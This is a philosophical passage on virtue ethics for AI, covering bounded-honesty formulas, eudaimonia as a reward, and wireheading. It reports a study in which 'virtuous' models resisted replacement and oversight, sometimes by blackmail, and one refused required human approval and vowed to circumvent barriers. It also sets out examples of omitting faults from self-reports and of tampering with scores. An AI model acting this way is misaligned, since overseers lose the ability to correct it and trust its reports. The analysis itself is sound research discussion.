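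Unlike Driver, Hurka thus doesn't treat virtue as a mere means, yet he remains a consequentialist in this version of his account. He adds that a deontologist can accept the same account of virtue, as W. D. Ross did. So showing that honesty has intrinsic value doesn't settle whether justification collapses. The critics' final step assumed that consequentialism and treating virtue as a means go together, and they would do better to drop that assumption. They could argue instead that if virtue is one more good to add up, an agent should lie whenever doing so would make enough other people love the truth.

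An Aristotelian will object to adding up virtue across people. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* argues that virtue's value differs from the *agent-neutral* goodness that consequentialists find in states of affairs. Agent-neutral goodness gives everyone the same reason to bring a state about. If virtue's value is different, the saleswoman's reason to be honest isn't a reason to produce as much honesty as possible, no matter whose it is.

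Hurka argues that virtue ethicists can't explain what is wrong with a person who cares more about being generous than about the people who need her money. Um (2023) discusses this objection under the name *moral self-indulgence*, an idea from Bernard Williams. In Hurka's view, loving a good is worth less than the good itself, so her priorities are reversed. Smith is self-indulgent too if what he really enjoys is being dutiful. The objection also gives a designer a reason to worry about any program that attends closely to its own record of honesty.

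### Promoting kindness kindly

Grietzer tries to describe an agent that values honesty without treating it as a quantity to accumulate. Both the 2023 post *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* and the longer essay in The Gradient use the slogan "promote x x-ingly". Someone who values kindness tries to make herself and others kinder by being kind. Someone who values science tries to spread the truth by publishing research, not by bribing or threatening her colleagues. In Grietzer's view, an action belongs to a practice like these roughly as a note belongs to a melody, so the practice has no strict division between means and ends.

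Grietzer also states the idea more exactly. Let *x*(*a*) be a rating of how honest an act *a* is, and let *X* be the total honesty of everything the agent will do afterwards. The agent chooses the act with the highest value of

$$
U(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big)
$$

Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. So the agent gives some weight to its future honesty, but never very much.

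Grietzer gives no numbers, so this example assumes that *f* can reach 10 and that *g* rises by one for every ten points of expected future honesty, up to a maximum of 3. An engineer asks the program about a fault in its own work. A completely candid answer scores 10 on *f*, but it will lead her to restrict the program, leaving only ten points of expected future honesty. The total is 10 + 1 = 11. An answer that leaves out an embarrassing but minor detail scores 9 on *f* and preserves a thousand points of expected future honesty. The total is 9 + 3 = 12, so the program leaves out the detail.

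Suppose that only an outright lie would preserve the thousand points. The lie rates 0, for a total of 0 + 3 = 3, so the program tells the truth. An agent that added up its lifetime honesty would lie, because 0 + 1,000 is more than 10 + 10.

No future, however honest, can make up for losing more than three points of honesty now. This protection depends entirely on the limits. If *g* could reach 12, the lie would score higher, 12 to 11. The limits also don't prevent repeated small sacrifices. A program that could always improve its prospects by leaving out one detail would keep leaving out details, and might never give a completely candid answer.

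One of Grietzer's examples raises a different difficulty. A billionaire promises 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. Grietzer uses the case to show that the most excellent mathematics isn't always what helps mathematics most. But if long division rates 0 for mathematical excellence, then under the formula with these limits Lurie should turn the money down, by 11 to 3, though almost anybody would do the division. Ratings of excellence can't sensibly be used to forbid actions unless they distinguish dull ones, like long division, from wrong ones, like lying.

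Valuing one virtue also isn't enough, because an agent that valued only honesty could seize a power station as long as it did so openly. Grietzer imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that takes excellent care of one couple and strips the Earth for computing power to do it better. To rule this out, Grietzer wants agents to do everything kindly, respectfully and peacefully as well as honestly.

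### Whether reward could produce such a value

Rewarding honest acts wouldn't automatically give a program this two-part value. In 2023 Grietzer was agnostic about whether ordinary reinforcement would produce it, and suggested that some special reward mechanism or feature of human life might be needed. The essay in The Gradient sketches a form of training in which honest acts earn reward but the total reward levels off, and gives four conditions for this to work.

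Honest acts must have enough in common that rewarding some of them makes others more likely. In experiments on language models, trained traits have sometimes spread this way, but not reliably.

Honesty must also sustain itself by producing the skills, trust or money that further honesty requires. Grietzer compares two routes to becoming a great stage actor. One is to become President of the United States first and then use that position to get roles. The other is to act well in a regional theatre and let each good performance lead to a better part. An honest car dealer takes the second route when satisfied buyers send him their friends. If buyers never return and never talk to each other, he may go out of business before his honesty earns him anything.

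Training in other abilities must not force the program to give up honesty. Grietzer thinks a nice engineering manager can keep getting more effective without becoming less nice, because there are many ways to manage that are both effective and nice. That may be so, but nothing guarantees that training will lead to one of them. The training that made o3 more capable also made it focus more on the grader.

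Finally, each successful round must produce a model that can help build a judge of honesty for the next round that human experts consider better. If this worked, the standard would improve with practice, which the dealer's points could never do. But an error could also spread unnoticed, since a model with a slightly flattering idea of honesty would pass that idea to the next judge unless the experts caught it.

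Even after all this, a program might lack the value Grietzer describes. The scoring limits the total reward, but the program's own aims needn't have the same limit. According to the 2023 post, the formula describes how the agent behaves, and the agent needn't represent any ratings. A program could therefore fit the formula perfectly out of habit, without choosing honesty for its own sake in Aristotle's sense.

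### Whether it is still consequentialism

A critic will notice that *U* is a utility function. Grietzer concedes this, and says only that such functions look unnatural and mix actions with outcomes. The concession matters little, because almost any behaviour maximises some function. The agent also passes Grietzer's own test for not being a consequentialist, which depends on how much the present act counts. A fully honest act accounts for 10 of the 13 possible points, or 77%, however long the future is.

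One reader of the 2023 post called the slogan meaningless or tautological, and expected it to lead to circular arguments. Grietzer pointed to the formula, which isn't circular because it takes the rating of each act as given. But critics of trained virtue can ask where the rating comes from. Whoever decides that leaving out a detail rates 9 and a lie rates 0 has made the ethical judgement, just as the dealer did when he awarded points.

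Grietzer's case for building such agents also relies partly on results. If a government promotes democracy with a secret police, and gives the police more money for every plotter they report, the police may take over. Grietzer argues that even someone who wanted as much democracy as possible should probably go back to promoting it democratically. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist would agree, and could install Grietzer's formula in a machine for that reason alone, remaining a consequentialist even though the machine wouldn't be one.

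Grietzer answers that the quantity such a designer wants to increase loses its meaning outside the practice. A philosopher trying to do good philosophy never has to decide whether, if Aristotle's work was the greatest achievement in philosophy, we should fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece so that it happens again. The argument works well for philosophy and mathematics. It is less convincing for honesty, because the dealer can tell that five lies are more than one.

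### Agreement about virtues, and competition without them

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defends virtue as a target for AI companies and governments in *Aligning to Virtues*. He argues that an AI with consequentialist values has an incentive to gain power to pursue them, that an AI with fixed rules is too rigid, and that an obedient AI will help its user harm other people. He would rather have politicians with integrity and kindness than politicians of any of those three types, and thinks the same may be true of AIs. He also says that people agree more about virtues than about most other values. For example, voters who disagree about whether a politician has done good often agree about whether she is honest.

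Readers of the post doubted that this agreement is deep. One asked whom a kind AI would be kind to, what a dutiful one would have a duty to, and whether its honour would be the sort that gets people killed. Another warned that virtue words make it easy to redescribe a situation. For example, attacking an opponent can be called justice if he has broken his word. A third thought people share virtues largely because they have to live and work together, so the agreement might weaken once AI lets them do without one another.

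Outcomes can be as vague as virtues, as the reader who asked about kindness admitted. People who agree to pursue "the best outcome" also disagree about which outcome that is. Another reader suggested that virtues have exact but very complicated boundaries which we understand only roughly, and that this is a reason for an AI to act cautiously. Ngo grants that virtues leave an AI more leeway, and that this makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. The problem is more serious because he also hopes that virtuous AIs will keep their values when somebody tries to train them to do harm, and an AI with a mistaken idea of honour might keep that idea just as firmly.

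A reader asked Ngo how people would choose virtues for an AI, if not by working out which ones lead to the best results. Ngo proposed a mixture of deferring to whatever processes produced the virtues we already have, trying out different virtues in different AIs, comparing virtues with qualities we already want, and thinking about their consequences. When the reader asked whether an AI would then need consequentialist values too, Ngo said it depends on definitions. Anyone who loves another person will want things to go well for her, so love can lead to a concern for outcomes. This reverses the critics' argument, since the concern for consequences comes from the virtue. It explains why a loving agent cares about results, but it doesn't justify wanting love in an AI, and on that point Ngo's mixture is partly consequentialist.

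A self-described consequentialist objected that if many powerful AIs compete, a virtuous one that plays fair would lose to one that will do whatever it takes. The same reader asked who would want the US aviation regulator run by an honest and fair AI that didn't think hard about consequences. Someone replied that a purely calculating AI with the goal of preventing crashes would destroy every plane and kill everyone able to build one. Both AIs are caricatures, and an honest regulator with any practical wisdom would spend most of its time thinking about crashes.

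The worry about competition is harder to dismiss. Suppose half the agents in Tennant's prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, the rest always defect, and they all meet at random. The cooperators then average 2 points and the defectors 3. If the cooperators can recognise one another and refuse to deal with anyone else, they get 3 and the defectors get 2.

Ngo's reply depends on something like that recognition. He regards virtues as traits that let many agents trust each other and reinforce each other's good conduct, so a group of honest agents can avoid the infighting that weakens dishonest ones. A sympathetic reader asked how such a group would survive defectors, and suggested that agents might have to inspect one another's internal workings to verify their honesty. Nobody can yet do this reliably, and a ruthless agent would have a strong incentive to make itself look honest when inspected.

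## Flourishing as the training objective

Ngo recommends virtues partly because agents who have them can trust each other and do well together. Aristotle also connects virtue with doing well, and a defender of trained virtue can use this against the critics. Aristotle says that people choose the virtues for the sake of *eudaimonia*. If a program's virtues are a means to a reward, that seems no less Aristotelian, as long as the reward measures *eudaimonia*.

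Whether this reply works depends on what kind of means Aristotle had in mind and whether a number can replace flourishing, the end he described.

### What the virtues are for

In Book I, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for an end that we want for itself, never for the sake of anything else, and that leaves a life lacking nothing. He admits that calling this end *eudaimonia* is a platitude, so he asks what human beings characteristically do. A flute-player's good lies in playing the flute well, and if human beings also have a characteristic activity, their good should lie in doing that well. Humans share nutrition and growth with plants and perception with animals, so he settles on activity that involves reason. Doing any activity well means doing it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it. He concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance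 with virtue, over a complete life, which makes virtue part of the definition of the good.

The philosopher J. L. Ackrill gave the best-known account of how we can want virtue both for itself and for the sake of something else. In his lecture *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1974), he compares buying a golf club with putting. A golfer does both for the sake of playing golf, but buying the club only prepares for the game, while putting is part of playing it. On Ackrill's reading, *eudaimonia* is a life that includes everything worth having for its own sake. Virtuous activity is one of those things, so it is a constitutive means to *eudaimonia* in the terms used so far.

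Other scholars read the chapter as saying that *eudaimonia* is mainly contemplation. Aristotle adds there that if there are several virtues, the human good is activity in accordance with the best and most complete one, and in Book X he ranks contemplation highest. If these scholars are right, courage and generosity might matter largely because they keep a city peaceful enough for people to contemplate, and the critics could much more easily call Aristotle a consequentialist.

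Rosalind Hursthouse's definition sounds more instrumental than Ackrill's. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), she defines a virtue as a character trait a human being needs in order to flourish. She compares the virtues to a doctor's advice, which is a patient's best bet for staying healthy but doesn't guarantee health. However, as Stenseke notes, she regards *eudaimonia* as a value-laden concept that leaves room for disagreement. A contented swindler isn't flourishing in her sense, so we couldn't first measure how well people are flourishing and then survey them to find out which traits help.

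Hursthouse also judges human traits partly as we judge those of other social animals, by whether they serve survival, the continuation of the species, enjoyment and the life of the group. We can describe much of this without mentioning virtue, so a designer could turn it into a reward more easily than Aristotle's definition of flourishing.

### Coleman and Stenseke's version

Kari Coleman proposed a *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, for machines in *Android arete* (2001). *Arete* is Greek for excellence or virtue. As Stenseke reports the proposal, an agent's actions all aim at a single end, and the virtues are "those character traits which foster the achievement of this end". A machine's excellence need not be the same as a human's. Aristotle's ideal person spends much of life in contemplation, which would be an unsuitable aim for a delivery robot.

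Stenseke adopted Coleman's approach partly to avoid a circular definition. If virtues are the qualities of virtuous people, and virtuous people are those who have virtues, a programmer has nowhere to start. Starting from a goal avoids this problem. Stenseke separates the *e-type*, the kind of thing the agent strives for, from the *e-value*, how much of it the agent has attained. When an action raises the e-value, training strengthens the disposition that produced it. The e-type is therefore the reward function, and it must be something the agent can measure and affect, such as food it owns, food it gives away or praise it receives.

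He deliberately leaves the content of *eudaimonia* open, calling it a "functional placeholder" for many possible values and ends. He says that different machines may need different ends, and that it isn't clear any machine could grasp human *eudaimonia*, which for one person might involve her health, her career and the results of the local football team. He calls the placeholder a "top-down backdoor" because a designer can use it to bring in values that the machine then learns to serve from experience.

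In this design, *eudaimonia* means little more than "goal". In BridgeWorld, selfishness served as the goal as easily as praise did. Aristotle, by contrast, rejects several candidates before he reaches his own. He says wealth can't be the good because we want it only for what it gets us, which rules out an e-type of owning resources. He also rejects honour, because it depends more on those who give it than on the person who receives it. People also seem to want honour to reassure themselves that they are good, so even they must think virtue is better. An agent that learns its virtues from praise reverses this order by treating virtue as a means to praise.

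### Whether the number can come before the virtues

Suppose the car dealer rewards his program for his customers' flourishing, which he defines as their health, savings and contentment six months after a sale. This definition doesn't include virtue. Honesty will earn reward if it leaves customers healthier, richer and happier, but so will anything else with the same effects. If flattery and a free repair service worked equally well, training would not favor honesty over them. The dealer's list of goods is longer than a classical utilitarian's, but honesty is still only a means to those goods.

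He could follow Ackrill and make virtuous activity part of the total. Let *V* be the quality of the program's conduct and *G* the other goods it brings about, each out of ten, and let the reward be

$$
F = wV + (1-w)G
$$

where *w* is the weight the dealer gives to conduct. Suppose an honest sale has a *V* of 8 and a *G* of 4, while a clever swindle that benefits everyone except one buyer has a *V* of 3 and a *G* of 8. With *w* at 0.5, honesty wins by 6 to 5.5. With *w* at 0.4, the swindle wins by 6 to 5.6. Virtue really is part of this total, but enough money can make up for losing it. A sonata doesn't work like this, since playing the other measures more beautifully won't replace the missing one.

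An Aristotelian might say that goods gained by fraud add nothing to a good life. The dealer can reflect this by setting *G* to zero whenever the act is vicious. The swindle then scores only 3*w*, and honesty scores higher at every weight. But someone has to decide whether the sale was a swindle before calculating the score. The quantity that was supposed to explain which traits are virtues therefore depends on a prior judgement about virtue.

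The extreme case is to reward only virtuous activity, and there Stenseke's worry about circularity returns. If flourishing is the exercise of the virtues, and the virtues are whatever traits increase flourishing, then any list of traits will pass. Honesty qualifies because it increases honest acts, which count as flourishing once honesty is on the list, and cunning would qualify in the same way. Aristotle gives more basis for choosing between lists, because he makes a claim about human reason in Book I of the Nicomachean Ethics and then describes courage, generosity and the other virtues at length.

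A circular definition needn't prevent training, though. A comedy teacher can reward good jokes without defining them, if she can recognise one. Ines rewards honest answers in the same way. She avoids the collapse of justification because she judges honesty independently of the reward, and calling the reward "flourishing" adds nothing to that defence. The label may also overstate what she rewards. Aristotle's flourishing consists in acting from a virtuous character, but a program that gives honest answers to earn points would score as well as one with such a character.

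### A reward learned from good people

Berberich and Diepold also want a machine to learn from a reward based on *eudaimonia*. Stenseke points out that in their model, virtues such as prudence, temperance and friendship shape the reward, whereas in his own the goal shapes the virtues. They give no formula for the reward, and call specifying it exactly the major challenge for combining virtue ethics with reinforcement learning. They reject pleasure and pain as its basis because animals have them too, and Aristotle was looking for what is distinctive in human life.

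Berberich and Diepold want the reward to come from watching moral exemplars, as well as from other people's reactions and the machine's self-criticism. In apprenticeship learning, the machine would use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from an exemplar's behavior, then train itself on that function. Berberich and Diepold consider using Plutarch's biographies and religious texts as data, but these describe too few situations, and the situations are old. They suggest instead asking large numbers of people to respond to a set of test situations.

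They expect these people to behave better than usual because they know someone is recording them. That may improve the data, but the machine would learn from people who, like the pickpocket, were partly trying to look good.

Starting with the exemplar answers the objection that the ethics really comes from the reward function, since a designer would correct the function if it didn't match the exemplar. But behaviour alone may not reveal what the exemplar values, and a machine that inferred the wrong values could act differently from her when circumstances changed. The method also assumes that she was maximising some quantity, which a virtue ethicist might deny.

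### Whether the machine would tamper with its reward

Berberich and Diepold claim that a virtuous machine programmed to pursue *eudaimonia* would not be prone to *wireheading*, which means stimulating one's own reward centre instead of doing anything worthwhile. They reason that *eudaimonia* is a successful way of living, not a pleasant state of mind. This is a good point about people, since a woman who wants to be a good doctor has no use for a drug that makes her feel like one.

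The argument doesn't carry over directly to a trained machine, because training gives the machine a score, which can be wrong. Suppose honest work scores 0.9 on average, while altering the scoring program scores 1. A machine that aims at living well will leave the program alone, since a false score wouldn't make its life any better, but a machine that aims at the score will alter the program, even if the designers labelled the score "*eudaimonia*". The later version of o3 shows that training can move a model towards aiming at the score. So Berberich and Diepold are right about a machine that already has the right motive, but they haven't shown that rewarding *eudaimonia* would produce that motive.

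Berberich and Diepold offer a better defence when they discuss temperance. Designers can't write down the correct moral reward, so they use a rough measure of it, and such measures get worse when people aim at them. School grades, for example, become a worse measure of education once students care only about grades. Berberich and Diepold therefore propose that a machine should always be uncertain about its reward function.

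To see how this might help, suppose the machine gives probability *p* to the idea that the score is what really matters, and 1 − *p* to the idea that honest work is what matters. Tampering is worth 1 if the first idea is right and 0 if the second is, so its expected value is *p*. Honest work is worth 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its expected value is 1 − 0.1*p*. Honest work is therefore better as long as *p* is below about 0.91. The protection fails if experience makes the machine nearly certain that only the score matters, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent that.

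Berberich and Diepold also argue that even a superintelligent machine wouldn't remove its own temperance. It could rewrite a barrier that its developers had added from outside, but temperance would be part of its character, and the machine would flourish by acting temperately. This gives a machine a reason to keep whatever character it already has, even if that character is greedy.

### Whose flourishing

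The dealer's reward measured his customers' flourishing, and most designers would also want machines to serve human beings. In that case the machine's honesty is good for us in the way a knife's sharpness is. Aristotle thought a brave person's courage was part of her own good life. The program's honesty isn't part of the customer's good life in that way, because the customer isn't the one who is honest.

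Friendship might be an exception, since Aristotle thought a good life includes virtuous friends, though few people need that kind of friendship from a program that sells cars. Berberich and Diepold conclude that a machine would have a chance of perfect friendship with a human only if it were truly virtuous and could wish the person well for their own sake.

A designer could instead aim at the machine's own flourishing. Stenseke warns that letting machines define and pursue their own ends could create unforeseen risks. He thinks they should for now serve ends that humans define, provided they don't suffer and using them this way doesn't violate their moral autonomy.

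### A constitution for a machine that flourishes

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested what happens when a model learns to put its own excellence first. They wrote three constitutions of ten articles each. The virtuous constitution, which draws on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, defines the AI's own flourishing as excellent reasoning and judgement and calls helping people "the arena of this excellence, not its substitute". It tells the model to treat instructions as things to evaluate, to refuse degradation, and to resist being shaped by reward signals. The subordinate constitution comes from Aristotle's claim in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. It tells the model to accept human authority and leave ultimate ends to humans. The third is a general "helpful and harmless" constitution.

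As in the earlier experiment with four constitutions, the researchers trained models to imitate rewritten answers. They used no reinforcement learning, so the study shows how learning such an ideal by imitation affects a model but doesn't test the effect of rewarding it.

The researchers asked the models whether they would make each of 779 statements about topics such as gaining power, avoiding oversight and becoming more intelligent. They also gave each of the larger models a job in an imaginary organisation, where emails announced a decision affecting the model's work, such as replacing it or requiring a person to approve its actions. They counted how often the model acted against the decision, by anything from a polite request for reconsideration to blackmail. In a separate set of cases, they counted how often it authorised something harmful, such as shipping a contaminated product.

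The table compares models trained on the virtuous and subordinate constitutions with a control trained only on helpful answers. All figures are percentages.

| Base model and test | Helpful only | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B: gave the risky answer about a statement | 49.8 | 49.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B: acted against the decision | 54.3 | 51.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B: authorised the harmful act | 17.5 | 8.5 | 63.0 |
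| Mistral Large: gave the risky answer about a statement | 60.3 | 51.1 | 35.6 |
| Mistral Large: acted against the decision | 51.6 | 42.5 | 20.2 |
| Mistral Large: authorised the harmful act | 78.2 | 63.3 | 82.9 |

The virtuous models resisted decisions about themselves far more often than the subordinate ones, but were much less willing to do harm when told to. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that reducing one of these risks increases the other.

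The paper's title is too strong for these results. On every line of the table, the virtuous model did no worse than the model trained only to be helpful. But it did worse in another test on Qwen, where a simulated user pressed the model over several turns to give up some power or resource. On a 1-to-10 scale of how strongly the model resisted, the virtuous model averaged 5.95, the helpful one 4.83 and the subordinate one 3.85. The researchers also started from a small Mistral model that was already helpful and harmless. Further training on the virtuous constitution raised its share of risky answers from 32.3% to 52.9%, while training on the subordinate constitution instead lowered it to 14.6%.

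The scoring also counts a lot of reasonable conduct as risky. In the test with the simulated user, asking "Are you sure?" before complying earns a 3 or 4, whether or not the objection is good. Berberich and Diepold wanted this kind of questioning from a courageous machine, which they thought should let people switch it off when necessary but ask for reasons if a child demanded it on a whim.

Some of the resistance went beyond asking for reasons. In one conversation, a virtuous Qwen model decides which documents a law firm can safely hand over in a lawsuit. A junior partner suggests that a human should approve each decision, citing only a colleague's remark at lunch. The model points out that lawyers who spot-check its work agree with it 99.1% of the time, and offers a trial on 500 documents. This is a reasonable response, but when the partner says the firm may make approval compulsory, the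 model refuses to comply and demands a written commitment to extend its independence. It also says it would press for a way around any technical barrier. Someone with practical wisdom could follow the policy even if they thought it was foolish.

The constitution's wording explains part of this. The researchers trained another Qwen model only on general instructions to be virtuous, such as "do what a virtuous person would do". It acted against decisions 43.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the model with the full constitution and 54.3% for the helpful model. Leaving out the articles on self-respect and independence evidently made the model more cooperative, though it still resisted more than the subordinate model.

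Berberich and Diepold also predicted that a just machine wouldn't pursue money or power. The Qwen results give this some support. The virtuous model gave the risky answer to 28.3% of the statements about acquiring power, close to the subordinate model's 23.3%. The gap was much larger for statements about independence from human oversight, at 43.3% for the virtuous model and 10% for the subordinate model.

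The study does not test whether a model flourishes. Del Pinal and colleagues draw on virtue ethics for the view that a rational agent needs self-respect and projects of its own, and they ask what follows if AI systems have well-being at all. The subordinate constitution also describes dependence on humans as good for the model. Both constitutions therefore give the model an idea of its own good, and training gets it to act on either one.

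### Flourishing as a way of deliberating

Grietzer's essay in The Gradient argues that flourishing, or *eudaimonia*, is a way of deliberating in which people try to take part well in something they value, rather than a state of the world for an AI to bring about. People who live well think about what they are doing, and Grietzer asks how that thinking contributes to their flourishing. If it mattered only as an exercise of reason, it would become a kind of ritual, but mathematicians want to advance mathematics. If it mattered only for its results, the good would be hard to identify. Talking openly brings friends closer, for example, but it is hard to say what the good of friendship is if not talking openly with a friend.

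Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that good mathematics of one sort, such as an elegant proof, tends to lead to good mathematics of other sorts, such as clearer explanations and stronger theorems. Grietzer concludes that goods which keep producing one another probably belong to a whole worth valuing for itself, whereas a consequentialist might decide that "good mathematics" is only a useful label for whatever produces the proofs and theorems. People often defend quantum physics by mentioning the technology it made possible, without meaning that the physics would otherwise be worthless.

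This helps explain how a virtue can be useful and still be more than a tool. But we can't use it to identify which traits are virtues, because bad practices also sustain themselves. A protection racket frightens shopkeepers into paying, then uses the money to hire more men to frighten them. Grietzer treats being self-sustaining as only one condition of a good practice, and compares it to health. A healthy tiger and a healthy human both tend to stay healthy, but that doesn't distinguish them.

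Grietzer argues that we have no direct practice of flourishing and understand it only as many practices supporting one another. If this is right, "maximise human flourishing" is a poor instruction for an AI. An AI could help with particular practices, as a good couples' therapist helps a marriage without living it for the couple. A designer could still train this with reward, since reward can strengthen a way of choosing just as it can strengthen any other behaviour. But the reward would depend on how well the AI took part or helped, so the designer could no longer reply that reward can simply measure flourishing.

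### Who chooses the end

In all these designs, someone other than the machine chooses its end. Génova and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, argue that being good involves more than computing outcomes or applying rules, whether the rules are written in advance or learned. A machine that efficiently pursues its assigned end might only be computing outcomes or applying rules.

Zare's account of emotion in language models suggests a deeper problem than efficiency. An emotion can be appropriate to its situation, but not accurate in the way a belief can. As Zare presents Aristotle, what is appropriate depends on the agent's situation and end. If so, whoever assigns the end also decides which responses count as appropriate. Suppose a robot hesitates when a frightened patient asks to be left alone. The hesitation shows good judgement if the robot's end is care, but is a fault if its end is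 to finish its rounds on time.

People also get their ends partly from others. Aristotle thought that parents and laws do much to shape what people care about, so a machine can't be disqualified from being virtuous just because someone else gave it its end. But adults can come to think their upbringing was mistaken. Stenseke distinguishes learning which actions lead to good from learning what is good in itself, and nearly all of his design concerns the first.

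His example of the second is a woman named Ewa, who wants only fame and fortune. A wise elder tells her that this isn't what she truly wants. The elder is wrong by her present standards, but as he explains the love and friendship she is giving up for her ambition, she comes to agree and starts to cultivate other virtues. Stenseke finds this puzzling, because it isn't clear how people can use their current values to judge that different values would be better.

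The puzzle is harder for an agent that judges everything by its reward. If Ewa scored lives only by fame, she would give a life of friendship a low score however well the elder described it, and she would never change unless something besides that score moved her. But if an agent may change its reward function freely, it could choose one that is easy to satisfy. Stenseke therefore advises caution, warning that agents that revise their ends could drift away from human values or find ways to cheat. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the universe into paperclips.

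He still thinks two limited kinds of revision are worth exploring. One is to learn new ends from moral exemplars. His agents, however, learn only from exemplars who already share their goal, so an exemplar could show Ewa how to become more famous but couldn't persuade her to want something else. The other is to simulate many agents and search for ends that meet each agent's needs while the whole population prospers. This could replace a selfish end with a more cooperative one, but the designer would still have to decide what counts as prospering.
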